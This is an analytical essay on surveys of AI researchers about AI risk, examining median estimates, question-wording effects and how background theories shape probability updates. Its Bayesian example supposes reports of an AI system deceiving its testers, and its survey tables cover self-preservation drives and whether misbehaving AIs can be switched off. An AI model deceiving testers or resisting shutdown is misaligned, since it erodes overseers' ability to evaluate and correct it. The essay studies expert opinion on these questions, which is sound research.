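# Reading expert surveys on AI risk when the experts reason from different theories

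## The surveys, and why shared evidence can yield different estimates

The number most often quoted from surveys of AI researchers about the dangers of AI is 5%. This is the median probability that respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) gave to future AI wiping out humanity or leaving it permanently and severely disempowered. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, ran the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents.

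News outlets mostly reported the figure as a joint verdict, though the researchers never agreed on 5%. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* is typical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described that January's headlines as variations on this theme, and argued that the survey may have leaned toward alarm. The 5% is a median, the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size, so about half of the respondents gave 5% or more and about half gave 5% or less. It would be the same whether everyone in the upper half had answered 6% or 90%. Most readers want the number as a measure of the danger, and how well it can serve that purpose depends on why the respondents disagree.

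### How the survey works

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, the team wrote to authors who had published the year before at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. The two earlier rounds used only NeurIPS and ICML. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found email addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of the total. Of these, 18,459 addresses worked, and 15% of the authors reached answered at least one question. Each respondent could claim $50. The team decided to offer this after a pilot in which it offered payment to one group of about a thousand authors and not to another.

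A response rate of 15% raises the concern that worried researchers were more likely to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and that respondents who had thought very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. The last point is the most telling, but it is more reassuring about bias than about expertise, since having thought about the subject made no difference to the median. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) also concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, which is not the same as being experts in forecasting.

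Respondents do not all see the same questions. At several points the survey software picks one of a few versions at random, and most questions go to only a fraction of the sample. The extinction question had three versions in 2023. One asked about future AI advances in general, another about humans failing to control advanced AI, and a third about the next 100 years only. Nearly everyone who took the survey answered one of the three. Because chance alone decides who sees which, each group is a fair sample of all the respondents, and a difference between groups that is too large for chance must come from the wording. (Some critics took the smaller counts for skipped questions. In fact 96% of those who saw a given question answered it, on average.)

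The timing questions use two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for every occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and both exclude work in which being human matters in itself, such as jury service. Respondents to the HLMI question are also told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the two milestones ought to arrive at nearly the same time.

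The most recent round is that of 2024, which AI Impacts published as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The three rounds before it gave these aggregate forecasts:

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
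| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap between the columns is at least 69 years, which suggests that changing "tasks" to "occupations" strongly affects how respondents answer. The HLMI date hardly changed in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in the single year that included the launch of ChatGPT.

The risk figures show no such jump. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the median respondent in 2016 gave a 5% chance that HLMI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as the example. The median on that question was again 5% in 2023. Of the three extinction questions that year, two had a median of 5%, and the one about failure to control AI had a median of 10%.

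### The spread behind the medians

The medians don't show how widely the answers varied. For the general extinction question, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, which can only happen if a sizable minority gave much higher numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, but about 42% gave less than a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" result from HLMI.

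That last question asked people to divide 100 points among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The medians were 10, 25, 20, 15 and 5. These add up to 75, so they can't be read as the answers of one "typical researcher". The means (23, 29, 21, 18 and 9) do add up to 100, but even they may match few individuals' views.

Many researchers are also both hopeful and worried, so sorting them into a worried camp and a relaxed camp would misdescribe them. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

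*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, is the most useful account of the spread in timing estimates. Half of the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and half gave the probability of reaching it by a given year. In the table, 15% of respondents answered at or below the left-hand figure and 15% at or above the right-hand one.

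| Question (2023) | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

The respondents share a profession and publish at the same conferences, yet some regard HLMI within 40 years as nearly certain and others regard it as very unlikely. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that respondents' FAOL forecasts implied for 2080 and for 2100, the answers fell into two big clusters, one near zero and one near 1. The aggregate date of 2116 comes from averaging everyone's curves, so the "50% chance" around then largely combines the views of people who are almost sure FAOL will have happened and people who are almost sure it will not. Relatively few respondents would recognize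 it as their own view.

Estimates from outside the survey vary at least as widely. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median between 40% and 60% before the talks began, on a question adapted from the ESPAI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists possible reasons why this differed from the researchers' median of 5%. The audience was a different kind of group, since its members had chosen to attend; the question had an added phrase about AI development going on "unimpeded"; the audience selected ranges, while the researchers typed numbers; and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. Any of these could explain much of the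 gap, and we can't determine which did from the two medians alone.

### Four sources of disagreement

Two people who give different probabilities may have different data, understand the question differently, have different values, or interpret the same data through different theories. Each cause calls for a different remedy.

The simplest reason experts' estimates differ is that they have seen different evidence. One researcher may have read the safety literature or worked with an unreleased model, while another has not. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety. If this were the only cause of disagreement, reading the same literature would bring their estimates closer together.

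Differences in how respondents interpret a question are harder to spot. The plain extinction question has no end date, and "severe disempowerment" could cover anything from enslavement to a peaceful handover of government to machines that govern well. Even a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), misstates the definition of HLMI. It describes HLMI as the ability to do most human professions about as well as a typical person, which is a far lower bar than the ESPAI's definition, the ability to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A respondent with the lower bar in mind will give an earlier date, and will seem to expect faster progress than other respondents even when they all agree.

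Respondents' values should in principle have no effect on their probability estimates, but the wording of a question can let them in. Whether an outcome is "extremely bad" is a value judgment, and a respondent who would welcome machine successors to humanity could give extinction a high probability and an extremely bad outcome a low one. Answers to questions about worry or policy depend more heavily on values. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* argues from over 4,000 researchers' answers to "What worries you most about AI?" that existential risk is not the main worry for most of them. That may well be right, but it does not contradict the ESPAI, since a person can put 5% on extinction and worry more about misinformation, which is nearer and more likely. Similarly, people may want slower AI progress because they think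 the risk is high or because they have a low tolerance for it, and their answers don't show which. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% of those asked said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, and 38% said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier development, but the two questions are too different to establish a trend.

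The remaining explanation is that experts hold different background theories. A person's background theory is the set of causal and conceptual assumptions they use to turn evidence into an estimate, such as assumptions about whether advanced AI will have its own goals or whether intelligence can achieve much without hands and factories. An estimate is theory-laden if the same person, with the same evidence, would give a markedly different estimate under another background theory.

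A survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, seems to be a clear case of different theories leading to different estimates. Asked who will be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, 46% expected a few actors and 54% expected dozens of states and other groups, with few answers in between. CFR thinks the likely explanation is that one camp expects performance to keep rising reliably with model size, data and computing power, which would keep the frontier expensive, while the other expects breakthroughs that make such models small and cheap. This fits the split in the answers, since more of them would probably fall in the middle if the experts differed only in how much they had read.

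Differences in data and differences in theory are often hard to separate. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that those in academia were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at frontier labs. Lab staff may have seen systems that academics had not, which would be a difference in data. Or people who already believe in explosive growth may be more likely to join a lab, which would be a difference in theory that existed before they took the job.

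### One report, two updates

A small calculation shows how much a background theory alone can affect an estimate. Suppose two researchers, Ruth and Karl, both start by giving an AI disaster a 5% probability. Ruth thinks that training tends to give capable AI systems goals of their own, and that a system whose goals would displease its makers has a reason to hide them. She expects testers to catch systems deceiving them often if disaster is coming, and seldom if it isn't. Karl thinks that AI systems reproduce patterns from human writing and will deceive whenever a test scenario invites it. He expects any disaster to come from people misusing the technology, so he thinks deception in tests is equally likely whether or not disaster is coming.

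Both now read the same report of an AI system deceiving its testers, and both believe every word of it. The rule for revising a probability, Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of such a report if disaster is coming, divided by its probability if disaster is not coming. Ruth and Karl both start at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose that under Ruth's theory, the report is 80% likely if disaster is coming and 20% likely otherwise. Her ratio is 4, so her odds are multiplied by 4 to become 4 to 19, and her estimate rises to 4/23, or about 17%. Under Karl's theory, the report is 23% likely in either case, so his ratio is 1 and his estimate stays at 5%.

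Neither Ruth nor Karl has made a mistake. Bayes' theorem determines how far each should move given the likelihoods, but the likelihoods come from their theories. Ruth's 17% is theory-laden in the sense that she would be at 5% if she had Karl's theory and read the same report. A survey taken before the report would have recorded identical answers from both, with no sign that their estimates would soon differ.

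More reports of the same kind make matters worse.

| Reports so far | Ruth's estimate | Karl's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 17% | 5% |
| 2 | 46% | 5% |
| 3 | 77% | 5% |
| 4 | 93% | 5% |

The table treats the reports as independent given the eventual outcome. That is a generous assumption, since four papers from one team about one model are weaker evidence than four separate findings. With overlapping reports, Ruth's estimate would still rise, but more slowly, and Karl's would still not change.

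People often expect that sharing enough evidence will lead to agreement, and it does when they differ only in their starting points. If Karl had started at 1% and shared Ruth's likelihoods, six independent reports would have raised his estimate to about 98% and hers to over 99%. But here they started from the same estimate and disagree about what the evidence means, so every further report of this kind pushes them further apart.

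The first report also gives no evidence about which theory is correct, because it was equally likely under both. Before it appeared, its overall probability under Ruth's theory was 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 23%, and its probability under Karl's was also 23%. A long run of reports would begin to distinguish the theories, since after the first report the chance of a second is 30% under Ruth's theory and still 23% under Karl's. But this helps only if Karl is committed to that rate. If he can say after each report that more testers are now looking, no number of reports can count against his theory.

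Testing the theories against each other requires an observation that they predict differently. Suppose the testers remove everything from their scenario that might invite deception and run it again. Ruth, who attributes the behavior to the system's own goals, might give a 70% chance that it persists, while Karl, who attributes it to the scenario, might give 20%. If it does persist, a colleague who began at even odds between the theories should favor Ruth's by 7 to 2, or 78%. If it disappears, the colleague should lower the probability of her theory to 27%. The result justifies these updates only if Ruth and Karl both stated their probabilities beforehand.

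Such observations are hard to find for the real theories. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed largely agreed about the near future, in which AI agents get better at coding and mathematics and then at AI development itself. Their predictions diverged from the point at which AI systems become autonomous developers of AI, where nobody yet had data. The ESPAI may show a trace of the same difficulty. Each round asked some respondents about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2016 and 2023, 29% rated the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct. The respondents were not the same people, so the match could be partly luck. Still, seven years of rapid and very public progress brought the expected date of HLMI forward by 14 years, while the split over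 this argument barely changed, perhaps because none of that progress showed what happens once machines do nearly all the research.

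## Experiments with question wording

We need to know how much the questionnaire contributes to the spread in researchers' answers before attributing that spread to their theories. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording or answer format when the question is meant to be the same. Some of the framing effects survey teams have found are larger than any change in answers that years of AI progress have produced.

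### Tasks, occupations and answer formats

The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL in the 2023 ESPAI is odd in both size and direction. Machines that can do every task can do every bundle of tasks, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet respondents put it decades later in 2023, as they had in 2016 (by 75 years) and 2022 (by 104 years).

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, and they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question, which 1,714 people answered, included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, the 774 respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

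The instruction about disruption probably explains little. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and FAOL a 10% chance within 50. If respondents are consistent, the chance of FAOL must be at least the chance that science goes on undisturbed, multiplied by 50%. For that product to be 10% or less, the chance of undisturbed science can't exceed 20%. So AI researchers would have to think it at least 80% likely that something will seriously disrupt science within a few decades, which would be a more startling finding than anything in the headlines. (The two medians come from different groups, so this is only a rough check.)

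The warm-up questions are a more plausible cause of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Full automation can't happen until the last occupation is automated, and the FAOL group had just pictured that occupation. HLMI likewise has to wait for the last task, but nobody had asked the HLMI group to imagine that task. Asking about FAOL without the warm-up questions would show how much of the gap they cause.

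A third estimate from the same survey is close to the HLMI forecast. AI Impacts asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median answer implied another 19 years. The direct forecasts were 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The projection covers single areas of AI and ignores any acceleration, but it does make the FAOL forecast look like the outlier.

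*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the 69-year gap among the limitations of expert surveys. But a long wait between the two milestones would have been reasonable under the paper's own mistaken definition of HLMI.

In both of the survey's answer formats, by contrast, respondents give three points on the same curve of probability over time. In what AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing, they gave years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they gave chances for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, except that the last figure for HLMI was 40, a mistake in an early round that the team kept for consistency.

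In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group's curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI at 17 years, while the fixed-years group's curve reached it at 34. The fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups, so it depends partly on the team's decision to give each format to half of the sample.

The 17-year difference due to format alone is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. That movement was probably real, however, because both rounds used both formats, and even the group with the later forecast in 2023 gave 34 years, compared with 37 in the combined 2022 forecast. Comparing rounds that used the same wording is therefore safer than relying on any single date.

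### The three extinction questions

The ESPAI had three versions of its extinction question. The general version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the ...". The loss-of-control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version added a time limit to the general one.

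| Version (2023) | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The loss-of-control version had the highest median, which is incoherent. Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so a consistent person must give the general version at least as high a probability. No individual respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. But the groups were random, so if everyone in the sample were consistent, the median for the general version would also be at least as high, apart from chance differences between the groups.

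Psychologists call this pattern the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than the broader event that includes it. The phrase "inability to control" gives respondents a story that they would have to come up with themselves if asked only about "future AI advances."

The median doubled, but the share of respondents at 10% or above rose by only four percentage points, from 47% to 51%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, that small shift was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. With groups of this size, a gap of four points or more would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. The 2022 medians were also 5% and 10%, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although those groups had only 149 and 162 people.

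The median has the opposite problem in the 100-year version, where it hides that respondents did notice the time limit. The median is the same as in the general version, but the share of respondents giving at least 10% was six points lower. That difference is harder to put down to chance, and it goes in the expected direction, because a risk within a century can't exceed the risk over all time.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace treats the similar medians as a sign that the result is robust. Grace argues that since the median risk for the next century is 5%, the typical researcher must put the general risk, which has no time limit, at 5% or more. The logic is sound, but applied to the loss-of-control version, it implies a general risk of at least 10%, whereas the median answer to the general question was 5%.

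Almost everyone who saw an extinction question had also divided 100 points among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, so the two sets of answers can be compared. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, against 16.2% for the general extinction question. One would expect the reverse, since "extremely bad" also covers other disasters and respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that such answers could be consistent if some people think severe disempowerment would be good. That may be true of a few. A more mundane possible explanation is the format, since points for one outcome have to come from the other four, whereas a respondent who types a single probability doesn't have to lower any other answer. AI Impacts has released the anonymized answers, so anyone can count how many respondents answered the two questions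 inconsistently.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The largest known wording effect on this subject comes from a survey of the public, described in a 2023 report by Karger and colleagues. The report also covers the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) debated risks to humanity. The survey's respondents were from outside the tournament. According to Grace and colleagues, they were lay people with college degrees.

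When these people answered with a percentage, their median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events, it was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. (Accounts of the question differ. Grace and colleagues describe it as being about existential risk from AI, while the critic Yarrow Bouchard describes it as being about human extinction by 2100.)

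One of the examples was the chance of dying from a lightning strike, given as 1 in 300,000. The median respondent in that format therefore rated the disaster as 50 times less likely than a death by lightning. Perhaps the examples gave people a sense of scale that they had lacked, or perhaps a list of tiny numbers made a tiny number seem like the expected answer. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and it also changed the answer format and added examples at the same time. A better experiment would have four groups, one for each combination of format (percentages or "1 in X") and examples (shown or not), and ideally a fifth that saw examples of common events.

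Critics of the ESPAI have naturally asked whether its 5% is inflated in the same way. Grace gives several reasons to doubt it:

- A researcher who really believed in a risk of 0.0001%, and felt obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1, not 5.
- Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it is hard to see those as clumsy ways of writing a minuscule number.
- Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject have presumably come across other rare events, yet their answers are similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher.
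- The effect has appeared only once, and the lower answers may not be the more reliable ones.

The first two reasons are weaker than they look. The college graduates' median was also 5% when they used percentages, so the same argument would have shown that they couldn't have meant a tiny number either, yet a different format brought their median down to almost nothing. The point about researchers having thought about the subject is better, because it concerns the population in question. AI researchers also work with probabilities professionally, which should shrink the effect, but a 750,000-fold effect could shrink a great deal and still matter. If the format lowered researchers' median only tenfold, 5% would become 0.5%. Running the "1 in X" version on a random part of the next ESPAI would cost very little.

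### A vote share reported as a probability

A report sometimes describes a different question from the one respondents answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and finds new cures for cancer.

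The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But it had asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030, while another thinks there is a 23% chance that every panelist will choose it and a 77% chance that none will. Both have an expected vote share of 23%, but the chance that "rapid" wins a majority is zero for the first expert and 23%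 for the second. The second expert might even answer 0%, if they report the most likely result instead of the average.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied that forecasters need some way to settle a question as vague as the general level of AI progress, and that using the panel's later judgment lets the institute reward accuracy. This is a fair reason for asking the question, but it does not turn the answers into probabilities. Murphy at first defended presenting them as probabilities, with the qualification that they concern the "best matching" scenario. But by December 2, 2025, the institute had reworded the result as the average expert's prediction that 23% of the panelists will say rapid progress comes closest. It made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Bouchard gives much of the credit to another critic, who writes under the name titotal.

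Bouchard also complained that the question might have pulled respondents toward faster forecasts, because even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and there was no option for stagnation. Murphy answered that "best matching" also covers a world slower than the slow scenario, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to see this. Bouchard reasonably replied that being sophisticated doesn't protect people from anchoring, the pull of whatever numbers or options they see first. The complaint itself looks weaker now, because Bouchard described the slow scenario as close to human-level AI or already there, which seems wrong today, at least for software.

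Murphy reported that even at the time, some people said the slow scenario had already come true. Another reader thought that was crazy, although both sides could use the systems they were discussing. Forecasting the panel's verdict therefore involves guessing how future experts will interpret conditions in 2030. Because people already disagreed about 2025, there is little reason to expect those experts to agree.

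### Worry instead of probability

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking for probabilities at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that the ESPAI's format treats respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and conceals their uncertainty. Their own survey, the source of the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's argument, included an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 replies into categories, and the most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3% of respondents named existential risk.

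The contrast with the ESPAI is easy to overstate, because a researcher who ranks existential risk second counts the same here as one who finds the idea absurd. The contrast also depends on the categories, since "alignment and control" was separate from existential risk and accounted for 4% of respondents. One reply in that category was about making high-stakes decisions with AI systems when nobody knows whether they are aligned with our interests. A reply could belong to up to three categories, so the two together cover between 4% and 7%.

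The 2023 ESPAI produced a similar ranking when it asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh for extreme concern. Yet each of the eleven drew at least substantial concern from more than 30% of respondents. Existential risk therefore looks like a much more common worry when people can choose several concerns than when they can name only one.

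The samples also differ. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 AI preprint authors in June and July 2024 and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the team analyzed 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited. Grace compares the 4.3% with the ESPAI's 15%, which is a little unfair because the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question. If only completed surveys are counted, the rates are 5.3% for O'Donovan and colleagues and 14% for the ESPAI. The ESPAI's rate is still much higher, but either sample could be skewed.

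A more direct charge is that mentioning extinction makes people worry about it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in ESPAI after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American that many of them had an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". One of his objections was that some questions required respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would come about.

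The ESPAI's figures don't support these two explanations. The question about "extremely bad" outcomes assumed that HLMI would exist, but respondents gave lower estimates for it than for the extinction questions, which made no such assumption. The loss-of-control version came closest to naming a mechanism, and its estimates were slightly higher. Both comparisons are imperfect, but if van Erven's complaint were right, vagueness should raise the estimate, and here it apparently didn't.

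Grace told the magazine that it matters whether most AI researchers regard existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In the FAQ, Grace adds that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried, and that the answers disprove this. These are good reasons to ask the question, even in a survey with large framing effects, but they give much weaker support to the 5% figure.

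Grace also points out that about half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, and that the main extinction question came at the end. Putting it last may have kept people from abandoning the survey, but suggestion could still have affected their answers, because everyone had already read "human extinction" as the example of an extremely bad outcome. Comparing the two halves' extinction estimates would be more useful. Because the halves were chosen at random, the comparison would show whether thinking about ordinary harms first lowers the estimates. A stricter test would ask everyone the open question about worries, then ask a random half for a probability of extinction, and finally ask everyone about priorities. If naming extinction inflates concern, the half asked for a probability should rank extinction higher.

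### What a framing effect reveals about belief

When wording changes the answers, the respondents may have no real opinion, they may have understood the two versions as different questions, or one version may have brought to mind a theory that the other did not. If researchers make up a number on the spot, the 5% median mostly reflects how the questionnaire was worded. If they hold several theories and the wording affects which one they use, their answers contain real information about each theory but are a poor guide to how strongly they believe it.

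Comparing the two answer formats for HLMI comes closest to isolating the effect of having no settled belief. Respondents are unlikely to read "the year with a 50% chance" and "the chance by a given year" as being about different events, and neither format suggests a theory of AI. So when the answers differ by a factor of two, many respondents probably have no definite probability curve in mind and construct one from the years or percentages in the question.

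Even a modest shift in the weight respondents give to different theories could produce the difference between the general and loss-of-control medians. Suppose a respondent gives 14% weight to a theory that puts the risk at 30% and the rest to one that puts it at 1%. The estimate is 0.14 × 30% + 0.86 × 1%, or about 5%. If the words "inability to control" bring the first theory to mind and its weight rises to 31%, the estimate is about 10%. Giving the narrower event the higher probability is still inconsistent, but people who never see the two questions together have no chance to notice the inconsistency.

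The same explanation fails for the college graduates. For their estimate to fall from 5% to 1 in 15 million, they would have to reduce the weight on the alarming theory to less than 1 in 4 million, and the reassuring theory would also have to give a figure far below 1%. Reading about lightning is unlikely to change anyone's mind that much. They more likely had trouble with the numbers themselves.

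Respondents may still be interpreting the HLMI and FAOL questions differently. Murphy considers it debatable whether automating all tasks amounts to automating all occupations. Researchers could test this by showing both questions to the same person and pointing out the apparent conflict. Respondents who then change one answer had not worked out a view. Those who keep both and explain, say, that a surgeon's job is more than a list of tasks were answering two different questions. AI Impacts already had test respondents talk aloud while taking the survey to refine its questions, and researchers could use the same method to study the gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers.

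If a question's wording changes answers by bringing a theory to mind, it should also change answers to related questions. The 2023 ESPAI asked some respondents how likely it was that AI systems in 2043 would take actions to gain power. A future round could ask this after the extinction question to test whether people who read the loss-of-control version give higher answers than people who read the general one. If the wording only nudged people toward a larger number, we would not expect the effect to carry over to a question about how AI systems behave.

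Wording should matter less to people who have thought the subject through. The ESPAI asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, but only 10.3% called it a particular interest. That group had fewer than 300 people, split across three versions of the extinction question, which is too few to detect a difference of four percentage points.

Wording can't be the main source of the disagreement, because people who read the same question differ more from one another than groups who read different versions do. Changing the format doubled the typical time until a 50% chance of HLMI, from 17 to 34 years. Among those who answered in years, the 15th and 85th percentiles were 7 and 50 years, a sevenfold difference. Some of them may have understood the question differently, and some were surely guessing. But even guesses are based on something, and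 to find out what, survey teams have to ask people what they believe about AI as well as asking for a number.

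## Surveys and text analyses of what lies behind the disagreement

If experts' estimates depend on their background theories, knowing what someone believes about AI should help to predict how dangerous they think it is. Researchers have tested this in two studies, one by asking experts about their beliefs and the other by reconstructing those beliefs from interviews. Both found roughly the expected pattern. But neither study reports probability estimates, so they don't show how much of the spread in the ESPAI comes from theories.

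### Tools and agents

For the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field used a language model to extract the main objections from transcripts of 42 interviews in which AI experts had responded to the case for existential risk, then reworked the top nine into the statements. The survey is separate from the 25 interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that does better scientific and engineering research than the best human scientists.

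| Statement (shortened) | Share agreeing, all | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
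| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

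Respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals tended to think that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. Those who expected self-preservation drives to emerge tended to think that researchers should be concerned. Severin Field calls these two clusters of answers "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". The clusters also match what respondents want to happen. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who would never build AGI rated it 1.8.

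One would expect this if theories drive the disagreement, but the evidence is weaker than the two labels suggest. The clusters are groups of answers, not people. Severin Field counted two answers as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. At least 20% of respondents must also have agreed with statements from both clusters, since 77% said researchers should be concerned and 43% said the risks are overstated.

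The clusters are also partly circular. "The risks are overstated" and "researchers should be concerned" are both conclusions about risk, rather than theories that could explain one, so we should expect the answers to be related. The more informative links are between a conclusion and a belief about how AI works, such as the belief that people will always be able to switch AI off.

The comparison between professions depends on a handful of safety researchers. Severin Field gives their share as 9.3%. The published shares for all the professions fit a total of 86 people, not 111, so 9.3% would be eight people. The safety researchers' nine average ratings are all exact multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Most of them had taken part in a Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

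Even so, those seven differ most from the academics on whether the risks are overstated (1.70 points), whether we can turn AIs off (1.64) and whether AGI is far away (1.32). The gap is only 0.52 on whether future AIs will be tools without goals, and 0.36 on self-preservation drives, which could easily be chance with so few people. So these safety researchers disagree with academics mainly over whether people could stop a misbehaving AI and how soon AGI might come, and much less over whether AI will have drives of its own, which is the question the words "tool" and "agent" bring to mind.

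### Tracing arguments back to their premises

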